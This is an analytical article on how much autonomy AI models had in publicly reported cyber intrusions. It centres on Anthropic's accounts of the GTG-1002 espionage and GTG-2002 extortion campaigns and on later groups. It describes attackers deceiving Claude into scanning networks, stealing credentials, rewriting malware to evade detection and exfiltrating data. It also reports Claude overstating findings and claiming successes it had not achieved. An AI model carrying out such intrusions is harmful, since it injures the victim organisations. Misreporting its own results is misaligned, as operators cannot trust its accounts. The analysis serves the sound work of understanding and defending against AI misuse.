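# How Autonomous Are AI-Directed Cyber Intrusions? The Evidence from Publicly Reported Cases

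## What it means for an AI to direct an intrusion

In a computer intrusion, someone enters a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. An intrusion campaign is a series of break-ins or attempted break-ins by one actor with a single aim. Attackers have always used software, but people wrote its instructions in advance or typed them during the break-in. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and victims have published accounts of break-ins in which an AI model wrote many of the instructions itself and ran them on the victim's machines.

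Published accounts describe AI-directed intrusions in loose terms. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "orchestrated" in its title. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) uses the term "highly-automated intrusions". Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), published a few weeks later, uses "fully automated". A reader can't tell from these terms whether a person picked the victim, approved the break-in or looked at the results. Answering those questions requires breaking an intrusion into its parts.

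### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a thief wants to make money from the patient files of a chain of dental clinics. The first stage, choosing a target, consists almost entirely of making decisions. The thief chooses dentists over a law firm or a school because dentists hold health records and seldom employ security staff. The labour in this stage is only an afternoon of reading.

Reconnaissance, by contrast, takes a lot of work but few decisions. The thief has to find out how many clinics there are, which booking software they use, who sits at reception, and which of the chain's systems are reachable from the internet. That means hundreds of dull look-ups that a patient assistant could do just as well. The thief decides only when to stop looking and which weak spot to try.

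The weak spot is a receptionist's password, which leaked years ago from an unrelated shop and still works. Logging in takes seconds, but the decision to do it is serious. Until now the thief has only looked, whereas logging in is a crime that the chain may notice.

The receptionist's account opens only one clinic's appointment book, and the patient files are stored elsewhere. So the thief moves from account to account in search of one with wider access rights, a process security specialists call lateral movement. Decisions are hard to separate from labour at this stage. Each time the thief is blocked, they have to choose what to try next, but these choices come every few seconds and hardly any of them matters much on its own.

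To steal data, the thief has to decide which files are worth having and how much to copy before somebody notices. The rest is mostly copying. To use or sell the data, the thief has to choose between demanding a ransom and finding a buyer, set a price, and decide whether to keep any promise to delete the files. These decisions are harder than writing the letters.

Specialists describe the same sequence in various ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "cyberattack chain". ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that many investigators use, divides it more finely, into 14 tactics with hundreds of techniques under them. Six stages are enough to show where people were involved in a given case.

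### Models, agents and attack frameworks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can draft a ransom letter or explain an error message, but it cannot log in anywhere. An agent is a model that acts through software tools in a loop. The model picks a step, the software performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next step.

Larger operations put an attack framework around the model, which is ordinary software that divides the work, keeps records and passes tasks to agents. Often a lead agent splits a job into pieces and gives each one to a subagent, an agent with a narrower task. In the dental case, the lead agent might assign one subagent to each clinic. The framework would keep a shared list of the passwords that worked, so the thief could shut the laptop and resume the next day.

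In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) call this surrounding code "scaffolding" and expect it to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and ordinary ones. They also note that ATT&CK has no entry for it. An investigator using ATT&CK can record that an intruder moved from one machine to another, but has no standard way to record that a model chose the route.

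Automation is not new. A simple script can try a thousand leaked passwords on a login page overnight, unattended, but it cannot adapt when something unexpected happens. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes earlier security automation as running predefined workflows that people had to update by hand, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in. *CAI Fluency* (2025) makes a similar distinction between automation, which executes predefined tasks without people, and autonomy, which means adapting to situations that nobody programmed. If the receptionist's password fails, the script tries the next one on its list, whereas an agent can read the error message, infer that the receptionist has left the company, and look for the successor.

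The absence of a human operator is therefore weak evidence that an AI directed an intrusion. Destructive malware ran without anyone steering it well before language models could use tools. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores eleven documented incidents by how much human control they left, and its list includes the older malware Shamoon, Olympic Destroyer and Industroyer2. The paper leaves out the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because forensic evidence shows that a human operator was behind the actions. So an account of an AI-directed intrusion has to establish both that no person was choosing the steps and that a model was choosing them, rather than software following a list somebody wrote beforehand.

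### Four levels of autonomy

The table sorts operations by what the attackers left to the model.

| Level | What the model does | What people do | The dental thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Advises or writes code | Carry out every step against the target | Asks how clinics store their files, then logs in by hand |
| 2. Directed execution | Acts on the target's systems | Choose each target or step | Tells an agent to copy one clinic's files, reads the result, names the next clinic |
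| 3. Gated autonomy | Runs whole stages through agents | Give approval at set points | Lets agents map the whole chain, then approves the entry and, later, the list of files |
| 4. Unattended operation | Takes a task from launch to result | Do nothing in between | Starts the job on Friday and collects the files on Monday |

These levels are specific to this reference, but they build on the range in the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That range begins with conversational help and includes operations in which the model executed while a person made each targeting decision. The far end covers groups of agents that worked on several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision, as well as scheduled jobs that involved no person. The range has no separate place for operations that pause for human approval. The third level covers these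 and is modeled on the campaign in Anthropic's 2025 report, where people approved the step from reconnaissance to attack.

Level 4 requires less than its name may suggest. The thief still chose the dentists, and the task can be as small as a nightly job that renews a stolen login. Other scales are much stricter. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels of driving automation that carmakers use and reserves its top level for a system that handles every cybersecurity task in all conditions, which it calls aspirational. An intrusion can run unattended from start to finish and still fall far short of that level.

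*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, also uses a driving analogy. With "AI-generated" material, a person drives and the model is a tool in the passenger seat. In "AI-augmented" attacks, the person and the model share the driving. In "AI-orchestrated" attacks, the model drives and the person sets the destination. The analogy is easy to remember but coarse, because the last category includes both attacks that a person monitors and is ready to stop and attacks that nobody supervises once they are under way.

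There is another reason not to adopt an existing scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and measures, notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test what a system can do. In an intrusion, the question is what the operator let the system do. Capability doesn't settle this, because a careful spy may closely supervise a very capable model, while a careless criminal may let a mediocre one run unsupervised.

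One campaign can also have different levels at different stages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hacker whose agent looked for targets and vulnerabilities by itself, while the exploitation with confirmed impact was manual. That is level 4 for reconnaissance and at most level 1 for the confirmed exploitation. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, one espionage group operated at two levels, with a person choosing each target and scheduled jobs emptying victims' cloud storage with no one watching. Because "autonomous" or "human-led" would describe only part of either campaign, it makes more sense to assign a level to each stage.

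According to the same report, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to make money from it, and whether the results were any good. A higher level of autonomy also does not mean a more serious attack. Anthropic says that several of the most serious compromises it found came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy changes the cost and speed of attacks and the number of victims one attacker can handle.

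### Three ways to measure delegation

Levels of autonomy describe how people and the model divide the work. Published accounts often also give a number, which can measure at least three things: the model's share of the actions, its share of the working time, or the number of decisions reserved for people.

Suppose the dental thief works at level 3 and the police later recover a complete record. Agents took 1,940 actions, such as opening a page, trying a login or copying a file, while the thief took 60. The agents ran for nine hours, and the thief worked for three, mostly negotiating with the clinics. The thief also made four decisions: which chain to rob, whether to break in, which files to take and how much to demand for them.

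The agents performed 97 percent of the actions and accounted for 75 percent of the working time. Measured by decisions, however, the thief looks firmly in charge, because the thief made four major choices and it is hard to name a fifth of the same weight. All of these figures are correct, so a news report could make the agents seem more or less autonomous depending on which one it used.

The first two measures are also easy to inflate. If the agents blunder and try another 2,000 wrong passwords, their share of actions rises to 98.5 percent, so their mistakes make them look more autonomous. If ten agents work side by side for those nine hours and the analyst adds up the hours of each, the machine share of working time rises from 75 to about 97 percent, although the thief has delegated nothing more. Working time is still useful for predicting the scale of attacks, because the three hours the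 thief spends on each victim limit how many victims there can be.

Counting decisions comes closest to measuring who directs an intrusion, but analysts may count them differently. One might treat "copy the files" as a single decision, while another counts it once for each clinic. An approval that the thief clicks through without reading also counts the same as one that took an hour's thought. The count should therefore come with a list of the decisions people made themselves and the information they had when making each one.

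Descriptions of the 2025 espionage campaign use all three measures. Anthropic put the model's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent. For one sequence of tasks, it reported that the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, cites the campaign as a case where people were involved at only four to six decision points. Each of these figures, taken alone, gives a rather different idea of the operation.

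### Who sees what

The police in the dental example had a complete record, but nobody outside the attackers' circle has had one for a real criminal campaign. What an investigator can say about delegation therefore depends heavily on which parts of the campaign they could observe.

AI companies work from provider logs, their records of what users asked the models and what the models did. These logs are the best evidence of who chose what, because they contain both the person's instructions and the model's steps. However, they cover only the company's own service. Anthropic says it could see only the use of Claude in the 2025 campaign, so its logs would not show a phone call to a receptionist or a session with a competitor's model. Attackers do combine models from different companies, as in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that, according to Sophos, used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's.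 If attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no provider log at all, and Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use such models to move their work offline and beyond oversight.

Logs also record a lot of preparation whose outcome is unknown. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, selecting those with enough detail to classify. In 69 percent of them, the user wanted help building attack tools, mostly malware. Users tried to spread inside a network with the model's help in only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent. Anthropic often cannot tell whether a piece of malware reached a victim.

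Researchers sometimes find a server that attackers have left open to the internet. They can then read the attack framework and see which steps it was built to take without human approval. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports one such server, which held an AI-powered hacking system along with its tools and data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. A server like this is strong evidence of how the system was designed and what was stolen, but weaker evidence of how often the attackers intervened, unless records of individual runs also survive.

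Investigators in a victim's network can see what the intruder did and when, and they can establish what was taken, which an AI company usually cannot. They cannot see the person giving the orders. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, saw almost no observable difference between autonomous and human-directed AI at the level of a single action, such as the response to a blocked connection. Pace and volume are somewhat useful clues. Otto reports that, according to Google's analysts, the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. But a plain script is also fast and noisy. A sequence of steps that changes sensibly when something goes wrong is a better clue, though it does not show whether a person approved the change.

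The last source of evidence is AI laboratories whose own models broke into real systems during tests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a breach of this kind. According to *BlueSTAR*, models under evaluation carried out the whole breach, through thousands of separate actions. A laboratory can have both the task it set and the steps the model took, so its test records come closest to the complete file in the dental example. They are least useful for understanding criminals, because nobody in such a case chose a victim or meant to sell anything.

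## The September 2025 espionage campaign in Anthropic's logs

The best-known case that rests on provider logs is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. In November, Anthropic presented the campaign as a step beyond an extortion case it had published three months earlier, in which it said people were still "in the loop, directing the operations". How big a step it was depends on how much of the work the extortionist had already handed over to AI.

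### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code on the user's machine. In about a month, the criminal may have hit 17 or more organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish victims' files, rather than locking them as ransomware gangs usually do, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, within two or three days.

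Claude worked at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped the criminal in real time during the break-ins, and disguised malicious programs, trying new methods when the first ones failed. It then read the victims' financial records, estimated how much each might pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victims' own figures. For some victims it wrote what it called a "profit plan", which gave the options of extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individual donors.

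In August, Anthropic said Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" about how to get into a network, which data to take, and how to frame the extortion demand. The criminal had given Claude a standing file of preferred methods, which Anthropic described as only a guide. In a sample session summary that Anthropic simulated for readers, the criminal wants Claude to move on to the next victim as soon as it finishes with one.

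That is hard to reconcile with the November description of the same case as one that people directed. They can both be true if "directing" refers to how often a person stepped in. The extortionist seems to have sat with the model and steered it through live break-ins, which is directed execution, level 2 on the scale above. The GTG-1002 spies stepped in much less often, but they chose what to steal themselves, whereas the extortionist let Claude advise on that and on how much to demand. So Claude worked unsupervised for longer stretches in the GTG-1002 case, but it is much less clear that it was given more important decisions.

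### The targets and the attribution

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but it did not name any of them.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The November report gives no reasons, and they came out piecemeal afterwards. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The group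 mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that the company could not disclose.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said under oath in December that the technical evidence came from the network the group used to hide its access to Claude, and that the operators' lunch breaks matched those in China. His testimony is in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

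Anthropic offered the office hours as evidence of nationality, but they also bear on autonomy, because an agent doesn't need breaks. If the whole operation stopped when its operators left their desks, it depended on them more than the word "autonomous" suggests. An operator who trusted the system would surely have left it running overnight. But the hours may describe only when people typed, and the agents may have kept working in between. Neither Klein nor Graham distinguished the operators' hours from the agents'.

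### What Claude did and what people approved

Before the first break-in, the attackers built a framework around Claude Code in which Claude, as the lead agent, gave small technical tasks to subagents. They lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and the real purpose wasn't clear from any single task. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

People handled most of the first phase, which was choosing whom to attack. An operator entered a target, and the framework set Claude to work, usually on several targets at once.

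In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weak points. It kept a separate record for each target, in some cases listing hundreds of services. Inside one network the group had entered, Claude mapped the internal layout and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases. Anthropic says nobody guided this work while it was under way.

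Accounts differ on whether a person was involved in the next step. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude gave a person its list of findings and began testing for weaknesses only after that person had reviewed it. Anthropic's shorter summary and Graham's testimony also mention a report to the operators after reconnaissance. But the worked example in the full report goes from the first scan to a finished attack program with no human action in between. Either the operators sometimes skipped the review, or the example omits it and so understates the time people spent.

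The third phase was finding a flaw and proving that it could be exploited. Claude researched the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it, tested the program and wrote up the results. A person then read the write-up and approved the break-in. This approval matters most for classifying the campaign as gated autonomy, the third of the four levels, but it came only after Claude had tried the flaw on the target and read the response.

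Once it had approval, Claude began the fourth phase, in which it collected passwords and other credentials inside the network and used them to spread. It tested them against one internal system after another to work out which systems each credential opened. People reviewed what Claude had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. In another passage, Anthropic says that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for spreading in general, which would mean they approved access to every system Claude entered this way, not only the sensitive ones.

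Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted data, identified what was proprietary and sorted it by intelligence value. The report breaks down one database theft into nine steps, from logging in with a stolen credential to writing a summary. A person reviewed the findings and approved the final list of what to take only after the ninth step.

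Two of those nine steps are surprising ones to leave to a model. Claude created a hidden user account so that the attackers could come back later, and it downloaded the complete results to a "local system". A hidden account is a lasting change to the victim's network that an alert administrator might spot. If the local system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network when the operator approved its removal, and the operator was deciding only what to keep. This reading is consistent with Anthropic's description of the final human decision as covering both the scope of the theft and the retention of data.

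In the sixth phase, which ran alongside all the others, Claude kept detailed notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Claude did not need human approval to do this. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying. The logs do not cover what those teams did or whether they used AI.

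People had to build the framework before any of the six phases could begin. Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system and said it took a lot of human labour. People also had to connect the framework to its tools, set up servers, and run the many accounts and the hidden network through which the group reached Claude. Klein said an operator would then enter a target and click a button.

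### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish a count of steps or a definition of a step.

At the peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. No one types that fast, so software must have been driving the model. But we can't work out the model's share of the work from that rate without knowing how many copies were running. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group spread its work over many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude. Suppose 60 instances each made one request every 20 seconds. The total would be three requests per second whether people checked on each instance every ten minutes or once a day. Failed attempts also add to the volume, as the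 dental thief's wrong passwords did.

In its summary of the case, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. At three per second, 3,000 requests take less than 17 minutes.

Anthropic also inferred, from the large amount of data that went into the model and the small amount of text that came out, that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for people to read. Claude does seem to have read the data itself, but the amount of text doesn't show what the operators did with it. Short outputs are also consistent with human supervision, since a busy supervisor would want brief summaries.

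The accounts also differ on what the 80 to 90 percent measures. In the full report, it is a share of tactical work, and people account for the other 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the summary, it is a share of the campaign; in Graham's written testimony, a share of tasks; and in his spoken testimony, a share of the work that people previously had to do. These shares could easily be different numbers. At the same hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said that complex attacks now needed "little to no human interaction", although Graham had written that a human operator was still fundamentally required at several points.

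Graham also estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, though he called this estimate preliminary. If all eleven put in equal effort, Claude's share would be ten elevenths, or 91 percent. That is close to the top of Anthropic's range, but both estimates may reflect the same judgement rather than two independent ones.

The report's two timing examples allow a more concrete calculation because each gives separate ranges for how long Claude and the operator worked.

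| Sequence | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, breaking in and looking around | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8 to 14.3 percent |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4 to 14.3 percent |

The lowest share in each row comes from pairing the shortest human involvement with the longest run by the model, which gives 2 minutes out of 242 in the first sequence and 5 out of 365 in the second. The highest share comes from pairing the longest human involvement with the shortest run, which gives 10 minutes out of 70 and 20 out of 140. Both pairings are somewhat unlikely, because a long run probably produces more to review. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the operator's share would be about 3 to 5 percent.

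This is well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The two ranges meet only if the operators were slow and Claude was quick. The simplest explanation is that the examples cover only the stretches in which the framework was running well. They leave out choosing the targets, managing the accounts, and possibly the review after reconnaissance that Klein described. They certainly leave out building the framework. Anthropic has not said how long that took, but if it took three engineers a month, or about 480 hours, that would be 16 hours of human work for each of 30 targets, many times more than the minutes in either example. The hours per target would fall if the group later attacked hundreds more.

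Another limitation is that provider logs can show how long an operator took to answer Claude, but not whether the operator spent that time reading carefully or doing something else. Anthropic presents the two tables as examples and does not say how many runs the ranges are based on.

People's role looks bigger when measured by decisions. In its summary, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report describes five: choosing the target, approving the break-in, authorising the use of stolen credentials, allowing access to the most sensitive systems, and settling what to take and keep. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

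Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions "per hacking campaign" most likely applies to a single victim, not the whole operation, because the full report describes Claude handling several campaigns at once, one for each target. At that rate, thirty targets would have needed 120 to 180 human decisions if every attack had run to the end. Most failed, so the real number must be lower, but still far more than half a dozen.

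If each decision took between 2 and 20 minutes, as in the timing examples, a complete intrusion would have required between 8 minutes and 2 hours of its operator's attention. That is very little for breaking into a government agency. Unlike the 80 to 90 percent figure, this estimate doesn't depend on the definition of tactical work.

### False findings

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to validate every result Claude claimed.

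The framework built later steps on Claude's earlier results, so a false result could send the work in the wrong direction, and the work could drift further the more steps it ran between human checks. But if a person had to check every result, that person's time would limit how many targets the group could handle, and the framework was supposed to remove that limit.

Some errors are much more dangerous to the attacker because they are harder to detect. A made-up password fails at the first login attempt, and a well-built framework could run that test without a person. But judging the intelligence value of stolen files takes someone who knows what the spies' sponsors want. If Claude labels a dull set of files as secret research, or overlooks the one document that mattered, no automatic test will reveal the mistake. Anthropic saw the most autonomy in data collection, the phase in which false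 findings would be hardest to catch.

The short review times in the examples are therefore puzzling. An operator who spends 5 to 20 minutes reviewing several hours' work can read a summary and perhaps sample a few records, but can hardly validate all of it. Maybe the operators accepted more output without checking it than Anthropic's account implies, or maybe they did the real checking later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Anthropic published no error rate, so there is no way to tell how much a careless review would have hurt the operation.

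The logs record the human approvals but not the reason for them, so it is also unclear whether the model needed them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude still had to ask for approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, but people had designed the framework to require this. They may have wanted to catch errors, in which case better models will make the approvals unnecessary. Or a state espionage service may require sign-off before anyone, human or machine, breaks into a foreign ministry, and that requirement could remain however much the models improve.

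### The dispute over the report

The report drew heavy criticism within days, much of it for what Anthropic had left out. Security companies that expose a hacking group normally publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can check whether the same group has been in their networks. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report therefore contained nothing that defenders could act on. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that the report did not say which tools the attackers had used, what kind of information they had taken, who was at risk, or how a defender might recognise an AI agent in a network, and that very little of it could be verified.

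The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity released its indicators and explained why it thought the group was using language models: some of the group's decisions made no sense, and its campaigns came quickly and were remarkably varied. Volexity cautioned that no single clue of this kind could be conclusive. It claimed less than Anthropic did, saying only that language models assisted the group, but outsiders could follow its reasoning.

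Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and did not want to give them to the general public. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI laboratories. This sharing partly addresses the complaint about defence, but it did not help organisations outside those agreements, such as a hospital or a small ministry.

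Publishing the indicators, such as internet addresses, could have helped confirm that the break-ins took place, but it would not have shown whether a person or the AI chose each step. CyberScoop reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the outputs were. To answer those questions, Anthropic would have to release session records or let someone independent examine them. Other attackers could use published records to copy the system, so a confidential review seems more realistic.

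Critics also argued that the attack was technically ordinary. Beaumont noted that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic itself wrote that the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Graham conceded that it produced no attack technique unknown to specialists. The disagreement is over how autonomous the operation was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said that the incident looked like advanced automation rather than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mitrokotsa found the 90 percent figure hard to accept because it is so difficult to chain complex phases together without human validation.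 Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account plausible in many details but probably overstated, since state-backed groups have automated their work for years.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, responded to this kind of objection in Live Science. He said the attacks themselves were trivial, but that people who dismissed them for that reason were missing the point, because it was new for an AI to run most of the orchestration. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, told the House committee much the same thing.

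Both sides are partly right, depending on the phase of the intrusion. Mitrokotsa's comparison is fair for scanning networks and trying stolen passwords, which scripts have done for decades. It is weaker for writing an attack program to suit a particular flaw, and weaker still for reading through an unfamiliar company's databases and judging which parts a foreign intelligence service would want. No script written in advance could do this last task well, because its author would have had to know what was in the databases. Even a sceptic who discounts much of the volume of Claude's work is left with some steps that used to require a trained person.

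Critics also pointed to the low success rate. Taking "a handful" to mean three to five, SC Media put it at roughly 10 to 17 percent of the 30 targets, and noted that this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI-driven approach. There is no figure for how human spies would have done against the same organisations, so the percentage alone doesn't show how capable the model was. A low success rate also matters less than it would for a human team. If each failed attempt took ten minutes of the operator's time, 25 failures would take about four hours. The greater risk to the spies was exposure, since every failed attempt gave a defender, or Anthropic, another chance to notice them.

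Others wondered why Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that they would choose an American service whose owner was likely to detect them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Their effort to hide counts against that theory, since people who want to be seen don't usually build a concealed network and spread their work over many accounts. Graham's explanation was that Claude was probably the best tool available for long coding tasks.

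Finally, critics questioned Anthropic's motives and credibility. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. A security consultant, Kostas T, rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack recalled that Anthropic's head of security had claimed in 2024 that one of its models could find complex software flaws, but a researcher then showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and its fix.

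The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and its report ends by urging security teams to adopt AI for that purpose. A month later Graham cited the campaign in Congress while arguing for government testing of models and for keeping advanced chips from China. LeCun had an interest in the debate too, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open-weight models. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably not have reported that spies had talked its model into helping them, that most of the attacks failed, or that the model made up results. Klein's description of the campaign was also more cautious than the report's title. Klein told CyberScoop that the operator could scale up dramatically but that the attack still needed a human, and "that's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

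Later evidence supports the general description better than the percentage. Most operations in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) show a similar division of labour. But that evidence comes from the same company and the same kind of logs, so it doesn't provide the outside check that Easterly found missing.

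## What AI companies' logs show about later attackers

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five more individuals and groups that can be compared with GTG-1002. Anthropic disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026. They are a Russian espionage group, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters, some Chinese-speaking operators, a Russian-speaking criminal and a French-speaking political activist. All of them used Claude's ordinary commercial models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

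The table summarises how each group divided the work. The levels are inferences from Anthropic's descriptions.

| Group | Work left to Claude | Decisions people kept | Level by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Phishing, commands inside networks, sorting stolen data, rewriting malware | Each target, and the direction of each break-in | Phishing: close to 4. Spreading: 2. Taking data: 2, but 4 for scheduled jobs |
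| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Finding a way through each network, copying customer data | General goals, extortion, sales | Spreading and taking data: 4 within a task, 2 across a break-in |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Scanning, searching for unknown flaws, work inside networks | Sectors to scan, what to do once inside | Reconnaissance: 4. Entry: 4 in some cases. Spreading and taking data: mostly 2 |
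| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Finding and exploiting flaws in websites | Targets, ransom demands | Reconnaissance and entry: 2 in one system, 4 in another |
| GTG-50029, lone activist | Reconnaissance, reading code, bulk copying | Targets, how to break in, what to publish | Reconnaissance: 3 or 4. Entry: mostly 2. Taking data: 4 within a task |

### One espionage group at several levels

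Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, defence bodies, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude at every stage but let it work alone at only some stages.

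The break-ins were level 2, directed execution, because the operators kept close control. Claude ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords and moved through their networks, while a person directed it and picked every target.

They gave Claude much more autonomy in phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins). Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. A person intervened mainly to refine the workflows' standing instructions. Once someone had named the targets, this stage came close to level 4.

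Scheduled jobs ran without a person, renewing stolen access tokens (the digital passes that keep a user logged in) and copying files from victims' cloud storage. It is unclear whether a model was running them, since an ordinary script can renew a token on a timer. Anthropic does not say whether Claude made any choices during these runs or had only written the code beforehand.

The group's malware production is better evidence of a model making choices. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious programs, then rewrote and retested any that were detected until nothing flagged them. This would be hard to do with a fixed script, because each detection may call for a different change. It is unclear whether a person approved each new version before release. Anthropic says in one passage that the system redeployed the new versions automatically, and in another that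 the operator used Claude to redeploy them. Anthropic does not report how many rewritten programs got past a victim's defences, and says only that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory".

Unlike GTG-1002, this group left traces that another company reported publicly. To reach travelling officials, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft (2026) described the campaign in July under the name CaptiveCrunch and attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. According to CyberInsider (2026), Microsoft had seen AI-assisted operations as early as February. Microsoft found the campaign and concluded that AI was involved from outside Anthropic's service, so it could not see what the operators told Claude to do. Anthropic is still the only source for how the work was divided between the operators and Claude.

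### Criminals who set a goal and left the rest to Claude

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who steal companies' customer data and threaten to publish it. Their method resembles what Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". The operator gives Claude a stolen credential and a general goal, such as finding customer records. Claude then examines the network, writes and runs scripts, and continues until the task is complete. The operator very often doesn't understand the network Claude is working in.

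This is hard to place on the scale. No person acts within a task, which makes it level 4, but the operator sets one goal after another over a whole break-in, which looks more like level 2. The answer depends on the size of each task, since Claude has little to decide if told to "copy this database" and nearly everything to decide if told to "get what you can from this company". Anthropic doesn't publish the instructions, but it does say that for one affiliate, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". That affiliate broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

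The 2,100 tokens came from a store where software keeps its users' sessions, and a single copying operation can yield hundreds of them. The total is therefore a better measure of how many users were logged in than of how much work the agents did. Another affiliate used ten rented servers and an existing scanning tool to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that developers had left in the code. The operation was huge, but everything Anthropic describes could have been done without a model choosing the steps.

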